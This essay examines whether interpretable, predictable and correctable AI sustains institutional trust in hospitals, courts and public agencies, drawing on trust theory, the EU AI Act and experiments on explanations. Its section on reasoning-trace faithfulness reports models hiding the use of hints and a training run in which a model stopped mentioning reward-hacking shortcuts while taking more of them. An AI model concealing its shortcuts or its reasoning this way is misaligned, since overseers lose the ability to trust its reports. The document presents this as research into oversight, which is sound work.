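# Does predictable, interpretable AI with real-time human correction sustain institutional trust in high-stakes use?

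## What is the argument that trust depends on interpretable, predictable and correctable AI?

Trust in artificial intelligence (AI) is the willingness of people and organisations to depend on an AI system even though its failure would harm them. It matters most where mistakes do serious harm, as in hospitals, courts, welfare offices and armed forces. Many engineers, doctors and lawmakers hold that such institutions can trust an AI system, and go on trusting it, if their staff can predict what it will do and where it will fail (predictability), learn why it produced a particular output (interpretability), and change, block or stop what it does while it is in use (correction). The AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence, reflects the same idea. Its drafters wanted human oversight both to reduce risk and to make people more willing to adopt the technology.

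### What the terms mean

Most research on trust in AI borrows its central definition from a paper about people who work together. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as one party's willingness to be vulnerable to another, in the expectation that the other will do something important to the first, "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that other party". The paper distinguishes this willingness from actually taking a risk. A supervisor who trusts an employee has risked nothing until she hands over an important account. In the model, people take the risk when their trust exceeds the danger they see in the situation. A safeguard can therefore change behaviour by raising trust or by lowering the perceived danger, and an observer who sees only the behaviour cannot tell which has happened.

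Lee and See, two engineers then at the University of Iowa, applied the idea to machines in *Trust in automation* (2004). They treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. The two usually occur together, but an operator may trust an automatic controller and still leave it off because she doesn't have time to switch it on.

They also asked how well people's trust matches what a system can actually do, which is called trust calibration. Overtrust leads to misuse. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Distrust leads to disuse, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Trust should also change as the system's capability changes, and it should differ between functions. Doctors who trust a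 tool equally for adults and infants, when it is much worse on infants, have the wrong amount of trust for both groups even if their average is right.

Trustworthiness is whatever in the thing trusted justifies depending on it, whether or not anyone feels trust. People can overestimate or underestimate it. Mayer and colleagues listed ability, benevolence and integrity as its components. Lee and See recast these for machines as performance (what the system does and how reliably), process (whether how it works suits the task) and purpose (whether people are using it for what its designers intended). Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, point out that much psychological work treats trustworthiness as something people perceive, while much work in AI ethics treats it as an objective property.

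Some philosophers reject the idea of trusting AI altogether. They hold that only someone who can make a commitment, and betray it, can be trusted, so people can rely on a machine but not trust it. *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025) describes trust between people as reliance plus an "extra factor", which different writers identify with goodwill, commitment or responsibility. Everett and colleagues grant that these philosophers may be right but note that people still talk about trusting AI. Participants in one preprint found "I trust the AI" natural to say and "I trust the moon" odd. An institution can set most of this dispute aside, because it can decide whether to depend on a system without supposing that the system has any obligation to it.

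### One hospital, two relationships

The philosophers' point is stronger for patients, because patients do depend on someone who owes them something. *Human oversight of AI*, an article in the online psychology magazine In-Mind, describes an imaginary hospital called BetterTogether, where an AI tool called DocBot proposes treatment plans. Doctors review each plan and change it if they see fit.

The hospital's managers have institutional trust in DocBot if they have a settled willingness to let its plans shape care, knowing that some plans will be wrong. Public trust is the patients' trust in the hospital, BetterTogether, since few of them chose DocBot or could judge it. Either kind of trust can change without the other. Managers might have excellent test results for DocBot while patients stay away because of a story in the local paper. Or patients might feel safe because a doctor signs every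 plan, while the managers know that the doctor has two minutes for each.

In *Trustworthy AI*, Slosser, Aasa and Olsen (2023) argue that in public administration, citizens trust the institution that uses a technology, not the technology itself. But they add that an agency will lose that trust if its new system causes, or even appears to cause, a sudden rise in flawed decisions.

### The argument in steps

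With the terms in place, the case for interpretable, predictable and correctable AI runs as follows.

1. An institution that acts on an AI system's output exposes itself, and the people it serves, to harm when the output is wrong.
2. It will go on acting on the output only if its staff can anticipate what the system will do, question what it has produced, and correct it in time.
3. Timely correction keeps errors from turning into harm.
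4. A record of use without serious harm then earns the institution's trust in the system, and the public's trust in the institution.

The argument makes three claims that are easy to confuse, namely that making AI interpretable, predictable and correctable raises trust, makes that trust deserved, and sustains it.

Evidence that trust rises comes from studies in which researchers give some people an explanation or a veto, withhold it from others, and compare how much each group trusts and relies on the system. Everett and colleagues describe the results for interpretability as mixed. Even a clear positive result would not be evidence about the system's safety.

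Whether trust is deserved depends on outcomes after review. A reviewer has to catch wrong outputs and also leave right ones alone. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 DocBot plans are wrong. A doctor who catches 60 of them but wrongly changes 5% of the 900 good plans adds 45 errors, so the hospital ends up with 85 bad plans instead of 100. If the doctor wrongly changes 7% of the good plans, the total becomes 103, which is worse than having no review. The premise that correction prevents harm therefore holds only for some combinations of reviewer and system.

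To establish that trust lasts, researchers need records that run for months or years and include at least one failure that people noticed, because trust in a system that has never visibly failed is untested. Lee and See report that research on personal relationships found trust based only on reliable performance to be more fragile than trust also based on an understanding of the other party's motives. If the same holds for machines, a good record alone will do little to preserve trust through a system's first run of failures.

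Predictability is less closely tied to trust than the argument suggests. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news. His staff can predict this, so they keep bad news from him. Similarly, knowing that an AI system predictably fails on a certain group of patients helps a hospital decide when not to use it, but gives nobody a reason to depend on it for those patients.

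In Lee and See's scheme, predictability counts as performance, and interpretability gives access to process. The power to correct has no place in the scheme because it belongs to the arrangement around the system. In the terms of Mayer and colleagues, correction works mainly by lowering risk. That makes the last step of the argument weaker than it looks because, as Mayer and colleagues observe, people may attribute good behaviour under strong controls to the controls, and so learn little about the party they are controlling. Similarly, unless a hospital with a clean record logs every correction, it cannot know whether DocBot or the doctors who repair its plans have earned its trust.

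### A clinical version of the argument

Anthony Kelly, an engineer at the University of Limerick, makes the current case for medicine in *Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care* (2026). He distinguishes two kinds of trust. Intrinsic trust grows when clinicians can interpret an output and see that it fits their own reasoning. Extrinsic trust rests on evidence that the system performs reliably across different patients and under real conditions. Kelly writes that "explainability fosters engagement, but validation governs deployment", meaning that interpretability encourages clinicians to try a tool, but hospitals should use test results to decide whether to adopt it.

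Kelly turns extrinsic trust into a kind of contract with three promises, which the developer makes and the health system verifies.

The reliability promise is that the system's stated confidence is accurate. When it assigns predictions a probability of 80%, about 80% of them should be correct. Statisticians call this calibration too, but it concerns the model's probabilities, not people's trust. The usual test groups predictions by confidence, measures the gap between confidence and actual results in each group, and averages the gaps. A perfectly calibrated model scores zero.

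Under the scope and equity promise, the developer states which patients and settings the system is for and shows that it performs consistently across groups defined by age, sex, ethnicity or clinical type.

Under the shift and uncertainty promise, the system should become less confident and pass the case to a human when a patient is unlike those in the training data.

For each promise, Kelly specifies the evidence, who produces it, who checks it, what counts as a breach and what happens after one. For example, if calibration worsens materially from its level at deployment, the hospital investigates, has the model recalibrated or retrained, and may suspend it. These breach clauses are the part of his framework that bears on whether trust lasts, because they set out in advance what happens when the system gets worse.

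Kelly's worked example is PrISM, a prototype he helped to develop for screening patients referred to Denmark's national internet-based mental health service. On data from 1,068 patients, its average calibration gap was 4.1%. Kelly suggests that PrISM could decline to give a recommendation whenever its uncertainty exceeds the level that 95% of validation cases stayed below. If new patients resemble the old ones, about one case in twenty would then go to a clinician, and a rising share would be a sign of drift, a change in reliability after deployment. His illustration measures uncertainty by negative log-likelihood, which can't be calculated for a new patient because the true outcome isn't known yet. In live use, PrISM would have to use another measure on his list, predictive entropy, which is calculated from the model's probabilities alone.

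The framework is more demanding than the general argument because it requires the hospital to test the system before relying on anyone to correct it. It is also still a proposal. Kelly reports how PrISM performed on past data but gives no measurements of whether clinicians trusted it more or whether a hospital kept using it. He acknowledges that many of the metrics have no accepted thresholds, so each health system must decide what counts as a breach. Checks are scheduled annually, with extra ones after a model update or a change in the patient population, so a fault that appears between checks could go unnoticed for months unless the abstention rate reveals it.

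### The legal version: Article 14

European lawmakers put much of the same reasoning into Article 14 of the AI Act. It applies to "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many uses in hiring, law enforcement and health care. The provider, the company that puts such a system on the market, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people assigned to this task must be able to:

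- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and watch for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or halt it with a "stop" button or something similar.

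These items cover all three properties in the argument. The first is about predictability, the third is about interpretability, and the last two are about correction, including what *Dis/ordering AI–Human Oversight* (Santuber, Costa Morais and Tica, 2026) describes as interface tools for real-time control. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, Article 14 also generally requires at least two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. An institution that uses a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, as *Judges-in-the-loop*, an article about courts, explains.

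The AI Act's mention of automation bias is unusual because it writes a psychological finding about human reviewers into a law that depends on them. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) find the provision lopsided because it requires providers to enable awareness of the bias, even though the bias also arises from the setting where people use the system, which providers do not control. They also expect a duty of awareness to be hard to enforce.

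Other critics doubt that the article increases trust much. Slosser and colleagues, writing about the draft, called its central requirement uncontroversial and argued that it neither increases nor reduces a citizen's trust in an institution. An interface that lets a person oversee a system does not guarantee that anyone will. *The Human Oversight Fallacy*, a position paper, accepts oversight as a necessary safeguard but disputes the law's assumptions about human judgment and how much reviewers can know.

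No one can settle the matter from practice yet, because these duties do not apply. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported that month in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force". The earlier date applies to uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, and the later one to AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover.

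### Is constant checking compatible with trust?

Mayer and colleagues' definition of trust creates a difficulty for both the clinical and the legal version of the argument. If trust is a willingness to depend on someone whether or not one can monitor them, then an institution that has to inspect every output does not yet trust the system. Durán and Pozzi describe a philosophical account in which trusting an AI system means relying on it without monitoring it. On that account, an institution checks outputs in real time until it trusts the system, so a hospital that still checks every plan after five years has not yet come to trust DocBot.

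Checking a machine's work also has practical drawbacks. Slosser and colleagues question the point of using a machine if every answer meets a "discretionary speed bump". Mayer and colleagues cite older workplace research in which employees took close monitoring as a sign of distrust and behaved worse, which led supervisors to monitor them more. Machines don't take offence, so they don't react this way, but monitoring them still takes staff time.

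Johann Laux of the Oxford Internet Institute offers a reply from political theory in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023). He draws on the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who argued that democracies produce trust because they build distrust into their institutions. Elections, courts and the separation of powers are designed on the assumption that officials may be incompetent or corrupt. Citizens can trust officials because they know these protections exist.

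Laux applies the idea to the human reviewers, who can fail too. He distinguishes people who can alter a decision before it takes effect, such as a doctor reading a DocBot plan, from people who examine decisions afterwards, such as an auditor. Either may lack the necessary skill or have the wrong incentives. He derives six principles for dealing with this:

- institutions should justify their use of human oversight, preferably with tests of whether it works;
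- auditors should rotate, so that they do not grow dependent on the companies they audit;
- some decisions should go to groups;
- no single oversight body should accumulate too much power;
- people should be able to challenge decisions and hold overseers to account;
- the whole arrangement should be transparent.

Laux acknowledges the conflicts among them. Rotation protects an auditor's independence but reduces expertise. Group decisions can cancel out individual errors or amplify them. The AI Act requires two people to check biometric matches, which he considers too few to gain anything from pooling their judgment.

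This answers the objection for the public. The objection assumes that the person who trusts the system also checks it, but in a hospital those are different people. A patient can depend on BetterTogether without monitoring it because others do. *Healthy distrust in AI systems* (2025) takes the related position that some distrust is a proper part of using AI. Laux cautions, however, that people tend to trust a system more at first when they hear that a human is involved, and that their trust is misplaced if that human's oversight does not work. His case also rests on an analogy with democratic government, and he does not test whether his six principles have the effect he expects.

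The objection still largely applies to the hospital's own trust in DocBot. The best available answer is that trust comes in degrees, and the hospital can check less as evidence accumulates. It might review every plan in the first months, and later only a random sample plus any plans on which DocBot reports low confidence. The share of plans the hospital acts on without review is then a rough measure of its institutional trust.

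Slosser and colleagues propose a scheme of this sort for public agencies. An algorithm drafts most decisions, perhaps 80%, and caseworkers draft the rest from scratch. During a trial, some cases go to both the algorithm and a caseworker, and an official chooses the better draft without knowing which one came from the machine. The agency can continually compare the system with its staff, and the official can't defer to a draft just because it came from the computer. They report no trial of the scheme.

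### Rules in place of understanding

Knowles and Richards (2021) make a more radical challenge to the argument's claims about the public. In *The Sanction of Authority*, they hold that the public has no use for explanations of how AI works. In the standard account of trust, a person assesses a system, decides whether to accept the risk, and acts. Members of the public can do none of these. They lack the expertise to assess a system and often do not know when they have encountered one. They cannot gauge the risk, and they have no real choice because institutions such as banks and welfare offices apply AI to them.

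On this view, people can trust the wider system of rules and enforcement, much as an airline passenger trusts aviation without studying engines. Knowles and Richards take three requirements for such trust from the sociologist Anthony Giddens: shared signs of what counts as trustworthy, such as a doctor's white coat; norms with visible penalties for breaking them; and someone with the power to impose those penalties. For AI, they propose standard documentation that outside auditors can read, a growing stock of precedents about which systems are acceptable, and regulators with the skill and authority to act on both.

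They even argue that explaining a system's inner workings to the public, including patients, could damage trust, because it suggests that people need to judge the system for themselves. But they would still bar a system from making decisions if nobody could explain to the relevant experts, such as auditors, how it reaches them.

This seriously weakens the argument's last step, in which a good record with the system leads to public trust in the institution. Patients never see BetterTogether's error logs. If Knowles and Richards are right, patients learn of the hospital's record only through bodies that they already believe to be competent and independent, and where such bodies are missing, even an excellent system will add little to public trust in the hospital. Their case is theoretical, like Laux's, and they present no measurements of public trust. But it leads to a different prediction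 from the simple argument. If trust comes from a clean record, public trust should fall when a regulator announces that it has withdrawn a harmful system. Knowles and Richards recommend such announcements because they expect people to take them as evidence that the rules work.

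## Does understanding an AI system help people trust it when they should?

People use "interpretability" to mean at least four different things, and what the auditors and other experts in Knowles and Richards's scheme can learn about a system depends on which kind it offers.

### Four things called interpretability

Some models, such as short decision trees and points scores, are simple enough for a doctor to follow by hand. The doctor can see that a score added two points for the patient's age and notice that the age on file is wrong. Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, accepts that readable models can do well at important tasks, such as predicting whether offenders will commit another crime. In many other fields, though, the most accurate models are opaque, so a hospital that insists on a readable model may get a less reliable one.

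Other systems have explanations added afterwards. For a model that predicts risk from patient records, a separate program may estimate how much each factor raised or lowered the prediction. For a language model, a second model may write a paragraph defending the answer. A doctor can check whether the stated reasons make medical sense, but she can't tell from the explanation alone whether the model used them.

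Language models also produce reasoning traces, the text they write while working towards an answer. A doctor can read DocBot's trace and look for a skipped test or a misread blood result, but she may not be seeing the original. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) note in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to show users a summary of the trace.

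Finally, researchers in mechanistic interpretability examine a network's internals to work out what it is computing. Nick Chater and Simon Myers, writing for Warwick Business School, think the field has produced real insights but may prove impractical on its own, because a network's functions are spread across billions of numbers. A doctor reviewing a treatment plan can't use this research directly, but developers may find a fault through it and fix it or warn the hospital. Chater and Myers suggest that users instead question the system as they would a colleague. The doctor could ask what DocBot would propose if the patient had no kidney disease, or point out that it gave the opposite advice yesterday. They caution that a system could answer all such questions consistently and still be unreliable or deceptive.

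### How much explanations raise trust

*Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) provides the broadest evidence on explanations and trust. It pooled 90 studies from 2017 to 2024 and found a correlation of about 0.20 between how explainable an AI system was and how much people trusted it, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Squaring that correlation shows that explainability accounted for only about 4% of the variation in trust.

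Much of people's trust in a system may have little to do with how it works. Atf and Lewis cite a study by Cech and Wagner in Vienna, where residents helped create a tool that showed their carbon footprints. Detailed breakdowns of the calculation hardly affected their trust. The residents trusted the tool mainly because they believed researchers had built it rather than a company seeking profit.

The correlation also varied widely between studies. Atf and Lewis estimate that about 78% of this variation reflects real differences rather than chance. The differences are large enough that the true correlation could be close to zero in one setting and nearly 0.4 in another. Most of the systems were also older kinds of AI that classify or predict, rather than chatbots, which can fluently defend even a wrong answer.

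A correlation like this does not show that explanations cause trust, since people who already trust a system may find it easier to understand. It also concerns how much people trust a system, not whether they should. An explanation that led people to accept a bad system would strengthen the correlation, even though a good explanation should lower trust in that case. Atf and Lewis quote the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin and colleagues, who argue that readable models may create distrust as well as trust, because they "simply allow users to discern whether to trust them".

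### Do explanations help people reject wrong answers?

To test this, researchers need questions with known answers. Palod and colleagues took mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's elite engineering colleges and had people judge the language model DeepSeek R1's answers to them. The 125 participants had finished high school, so they knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned a flat fee plus 25 cents for every correct judgment.

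The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five groups. One group saw only the question and the answer. Each of the other four also saw either R1's full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, a defence of the answer that another model wrote afterwards, or arguments both for and against the answer.

Palod and colleagues measured false trust, the share of wrong answers among those that participants accepted:

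false trust = wrong answers accepted ÷ all answers accepted

Someone who flipped a coin would score about 50%, because half of the answers were wrong.

| What participants saw | Answers accepted | False trust | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 57.3% | 47.3% | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Summary of the trace | 58.5% | 43.6% | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
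| Full trace | 64.5% | 41.9% | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Defence of the answer | 66.0% | 43.9% | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 57.3% | 40.9% | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

The group without an explanation had the highest rate of false trust, hardly better than a coin flip, which suggests that people who saw only the answer knew too little to tell whether it was right. Palod and colleagues write that traces and after-the-fact explanations increased false trust compared with this group, but their own figures show the reverse.

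Both the trace and the defence made people accept more answers. Compared with people who saw no explanation, those who read the full trace accepted about 15 percentage points more of the right answers and the same share of the wrong ones. The defence raised acceptance of right answers by about 14 points and of wrong ones by about 4. So the trace helped people recognise right answers but didn't help them catch wrong ones, which is a reviewer's main job.

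Showing people arguments both for and against an answer worked best. They accepted 57.3% of answers, the same share as people who saw no explanation, but they accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Palod and colleagues compare the method to peer review, in which an editor weighs a paper's strengths and weaknesses before deciding whether to publish it. An argument against the answer gives readers somewhere to start looking for a fault, while a one-sided defence gives them only reasons to agree, even when the answer is wrong.

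The sample is too small for this ranking to be reliable. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the gap between 46.9% and 54.0% is about seven judgments, which chance could easily produce. The gap in false trust between the best and worst groups is no more reliable. Among people who said they could not solve the problem at all, those who read the full trace had slightly less false trust (43.9%) than those who read both sides (45.9%).

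The best format also depends on how often the system is right. Suppose again that 100 of every 1,000 DocBot plans are wrong, and that doctors accept and reject plans at the rates in the table. Doctors who saw both sides would accept 7 fewer bad plans than doctors who saw the trace, but they would reject 66 more good ones.

Participants' opinions were a poor guide to which explanations helped. They found the one-sided defence helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer 83% of the time, compared with 56.5% for the trace, even though a different model had written the defence after the AI answered. When participants found a trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. If a hospital chose DocBot's explanation feature by surveying its doctors, it might well pick the one-sided defence,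 which led people to accept wrong answers most often.

A larger medical study found a similar danger for laypeople. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes an experiment by Orson Xu and colleagues in which nearly 800 people used an AI tool to diagnose skin conditions. Explanations from a language model raised laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when the AI was wrong, while physicians' accuracy held steady. If the two percentages are comparable, explanations improve laypeople's overall accuracy only when the AI is right more than about 62% of the time. Most medical tools should exceed that rate, but their explanations would still make the remaining errors harder to catch.

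People can still misplace their trust when a model is transparent. Shen cites experiments in which people relied more on a transparent model than on an opaque one that performed better, and found it harder to correct the transparent model's mistakes.

### People trust conclusions they agree with

One reason explanations fail to expose errors may be that people judge the reasoning by its conclusion. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed each of 800 participants a picture and description of a social situation, an AI model's verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable, and the model's step-by-step reasoning. The researchers left some of the reasoning intact and altered the rest by removing a necessary step, inserting a contradiction or adding an invented detail. Participants then reported whether the reasoning contained an error, how much they agreed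 with the verdict, and whether they would trust the model to make similar judgments.

Agreement and trust had a correlation of 0.82. Participants who missed a flaw in the reasoning trusted the system almost as much as those who read sound reasoning (3.1 and 3.2 on a seven-point scale), while those who noticed the flaw rated their trust at 2.0. Confident wording reduced the rate at which participants reported errors from 47% to 40.5% compared with neutral wording, but it didn't change their trust.

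These figures fit the idea that people stop checking once they like the answer, but Park and colleagues say that their findings do not show that agreement reduces attention. Noticing an error could also make a person disagree with the verdict. Moral verdicts are also a hard test because readers, unlike a doctor reading a drug dose, have no outside fact to check them against.

Participants noticed 69% of the contradictions and 66% of the invented details, but only 39% of the missing steps. They also reported errors in 15.5% of the sound explanations, so some of their correct detections were probably guesses. When Park and colleagues examined explanations from six AI models, missing steps were also the most common flaw, appearing in roughly 56% to 68% of the explanations.

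A hospital might use a second AI model to check explanations for omissions. In Park and colleagues' tests, a model instructed to look specifically for omissions caught 90% of them, but it also flagged half of the sound explanations. Reviewers who receive that many false alarms have little reason to take later alarms seriously.

### Is the explanation true of the system?

Even a reader who catches every flaw on the page can be misled if the page does not describe what the system did. Researchers call a reasoning trace faithful when it reflects how the model actually reached its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) defines this by the route that information takes:

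- faithful: question → trace → answer
- unfaithful: question → answer, bypassing the trace

A model can use both routes at once. The trace may then look sensible, and even support the answer, without being what produced it.

In a common test, researchers add a hint to the question, such as a remark that an expert favours option B, and count how often the model switches to B without mentioning the hint. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) recounts that Turpin and colleagues in 2023, and Chen and colleagues in 2025, found that models often did this. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes cases in which a model wrote that it saw no hints in the question but demonstrably used one. Such a trace leaves out the hint's influence, and Park and colleagues' readers found omissions the hardest flaw to notice because nothing on the page looks wrong.

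Researchers also edit the trace itself, cutting it short, inserting a mistake or paraphrasing it, to see whether the answer changes (*Lie to Me*, 2026). If it doesn't, the answer cannot have depended much on the text. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* reports that such tests suggest traces may be unfaithful, especially in larger models. Boppana and colleagues found that a model may keep writing out its reasoning long after its answer is settled.

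Other results are more encouraging. *Lie to Me* cites a comparison where models trained to reason at length were substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, although the researchers tried only one kind of hint. Traces also tend to be faithful when a model needs to write out its steps to perform well. A doctor therefore has more reason to rely on DocBot's trace for a long dosing calculation than for a diagnosis the model could have made without writing out its steps.

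Training can break the link between what a model writes and what it does. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a training run in which the training process could see a model's written reasoning and put pressure on it. The model came to write less about its shortcuts while apparently taking more of them. Shortcuts are ways of earning a high score without doing the task properly, such as writing code that passes a test but does not work. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but signs of them in the model's solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who monitored only the written reasoning would have wrongly concluded that the problem was shrinking.

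In a comparable run, Google hid the reasoning from the training process, and mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This suggests that pressure on the reasoning caused the model to stop mentioning shortcuts. According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) on the forum LessWrong, the run was also small and "not part of any production model". The figures therefore show what this kind of training can do, but they don't measure how the released Gemini 4 Argon behaves.

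*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper, describes readable reasoning as a promising but fragile way to oversee AI and urges developers to consider how their decisions might damage it. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, reports that safety researchers believe OpenAI's Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text. If they are right, reviewers can read less of the model's reasoning, even if the visible text is faithful.

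OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning. It examines how well models can solve problems without writing out their reasoning and how well they can control what that reasoning contains, though OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect measures. Better initial training and some design changes make models better at solving problems without written reasoning. Later training by trial and error, and training on text from other models, can increase their control over what they write.

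Developers may be able to reverse some of the damage. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its trace carries information about its output. They tried it on three models whose traces had become less informative, and monitoring improved in all three. The training also made unsafe responses easier to predict in models whose traces had not been degraded. A trace's value as evidence therefore depends on how the developer trained the model, which a doctor cannot tell from reading the trace.

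### Judging a system by what it does

If explanations can mislead, an institution might judge an AI system by its behaviour instead. Shen goes further, arguing that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust, while being able to run the system at will and observe the results is both.

The argument starts from what Shen calls a trust contract, which states the cases the system will face, the tasks it must perform and what counts as success. To assess trustworthiness is to estimate a probability:

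P(the system succeeds on the contract | evidence about its behaviour)

Shen then distinguishes four levels of access to a model. At level 0, people do not know it exists. At level 1, they know what goes in and what comes out but can run it only in limited ways. At level 2, they can run it on any input but cannot see how it works. At level 3, they can also see how it works.

Shen argues that level 2 is sufficient because anyone who can run the model on the relevant cases can measure how often it succeeds, so nobody needs level 3. Doctors trust electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work, and heart patients gradually learn to trust a pacemaker by checking their pulse by hand.

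Seeing inside an AI system is not enough either, because theory is a poor guide to how complicated things behave. Medicine requires randomised trials even when researchers can explain well why a drug should work. Engineers test large programs as well as reading the code. For the same reason, Shen thinks people must be able to run a complex model to judge it, though he allows that they could judge a very simple one by inspection alone.

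The argument relies heavily on its definition of trust. If trusting a system means expecting it to pass a test that someone can write down, then running the test is enough. The difficulty arises when nobody can specify the test or obtain the right data. Shen admits that ethical requirements can be hard to express in measurable terms, and answers that institutions should work harder at expressing them.

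He also concedes that interpretability can reveal problems using less data, and sometimes none. Suppose BetterTogether has no records of DocBot treating infants, so it cannot measure how well the tool treats them. A doctor who learns that DocBot ignores body weight when it sets a dose would still know not to use it on them. Interpretability is better for finding problems than for ruling them out, because a model that reasons correctly in every respect that has been checked may still fail in another.

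Shen's probability also describes how a system performs over many cases, while a reviewer has to decide one. A 90% success rate may justify a hospital in adopting DocBot, but the doctor can't determine from it whether the plan on her screen is among the 10% that fail. She needs evidence about that plan, which the experiments show an explanation may or may not provide.

### Contesting decisions and finding causes

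The case for explanations is stronger once a decision has been made. A woman whose bank refuses her a loan gains little from learning that its model is usually right. If the bank tells her that the main reason was a missed payment, and she never missed one, she can challenge the decision. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to identify the main factors behind a credit score when they deny credit. Atf and Lewis use "explicability" for the wider aim of letting people understand and, if necessary, challenge decisions that affect them. Shen accepts that explanations are essential where the law requires them, but he treats this as separate from trust. That separation is hard to maintain for institutional and public trust, because a bank that cannot explain a mistaken refusal gives the borrower little reason to accept its next decision.

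Explanations can also help investigators find the cause of a failure. Shen describes an image classifier that identified chocolate sauce by looking for spoons, because spoons often appeared in its training pictures of sauce. Tests alone would have produced only a list of errors. Investigators who know about the spoons can explain why the model would miss sauce in a picture without a spoon or see sauce where there was only a spoon, and they can tell which other pictures are at risk. A hospital deciding whether to suspend DocBot for every patient or only for some would most need to know which cases are at risk. Shen replies that engineers can detect and fix most faults by observing behaviour, changing the inputs and retraining the model. They often can, but without a clue to the cause they may have to try many changes before one works.

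An unfaithful explanation defeats both purposes, because it leads the borrower to contest a factor that played no part in the refusal and the investigator to repair something that was not broken. Where people have a right to challenge decisions, this is a reason to use a readable model if it is accurate enough. With a language model, investigators can treat the trace as a lead. If DocBot's trace points to an old allergy record as the cause of a bad plan, they can delete the record, run the case again and see whether the plan changes.

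## Can institutions predict what current AI models will do, and does that earn trust?

Investigators can learn from rerunning a case with one record deleted only if DocBot would have produced the same plan again with the record left in. But language models often give different answers to the same request. Most pick each word partly at random, and even when users turn that randomness off, small differences in how a company's servers process requests can change the answer. So the investigators would also need to run the original case several times to see how much the plan changes when the records stay the same.

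### Three parts of predictability

People who call a system predictable may mean that it gives the same result for the same input, that it fails where they expect, or that it behaves the same way after an update or in a new setting. A system can have one of these qualities without the others. For example, a model that always recommends the same wrong dose for infants is repeatable, but its failures will surprise a hospital that has never tested it on infants.

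Knowing where a system fails can be more useful than a higher success rate. Suppose BetterTogether can buy either of two systems, each of which gets 900 of every 1,000 plans right. System A makes 90 of its 100 errors on the 150 patients with kidney disease. System B's 100 errors are spread evenly over all patients. The hospital's doctors have time to write 150 plans from scratch, so they write the plans for the kidney patients and accept the system's plans for everyone else. Assume that the doctors' plans are right.

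| System | Accuracy | Errors on kidney patients | Errors on other patients (these reach patients) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 90 | 10 |
| B | 90% | 15 | 85 |
| A after an update | 95% | 10 | 40 |

Ten bad plans get through with System A and 85 with System B. System A's advantage depends on the doctors knowing about the kidney patients. If they chose 150 patients at random, they would prevent about 15 errors with either system.

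In the last row, the developer's update has halved the number of errors, but most of the remaining ones now fall on patients whose plans nobody checks. If the doctors keep to their old routine, four times as many bad plans reach patients as before the update.

### Early evidence that failures surprise people

Gagan Bansal and colleagues demonstrated the problem with updates in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019). Participants made a series of decisions with advice from an AI system and could learn from experience when its advice was wrong. When the researchers replaced the system with a more accurate one that made different mistakes, the team of person and machine could do worse. Bansal and colleagues proposed a compatibility score for updates:

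compatibility = cases that both versions get right ÷ cases that the old version got right

They calculated the compatibility score for models that predicted reoffending, deaths in hospital and credit risk, and found that ordinary retraining did not produce compatible updates. Developers can improve the score by penalising new errors more heavily during training, though this usually reduces accuracy somewhat. However, a high score is not enough. If the update to System A fixed all ten of its old errors on other patients but introduced 40 new ones, its compatibility would be 860 ÷ 900, or about 96%, even though the number of bad plans reaching patients quadrupled.

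People may not have an accurate picture of how language models fail. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (2024), Lexin Zhou and colleagues compared several generations of models on tasks such as addition, anagrams and science questions. The models did worse on questions that people found harder, but they made mistakes at every level of difficulty. The newer models also declined fewer questions and more often gave plausible wrong answers instead, which people checking the answers frequently accepted.

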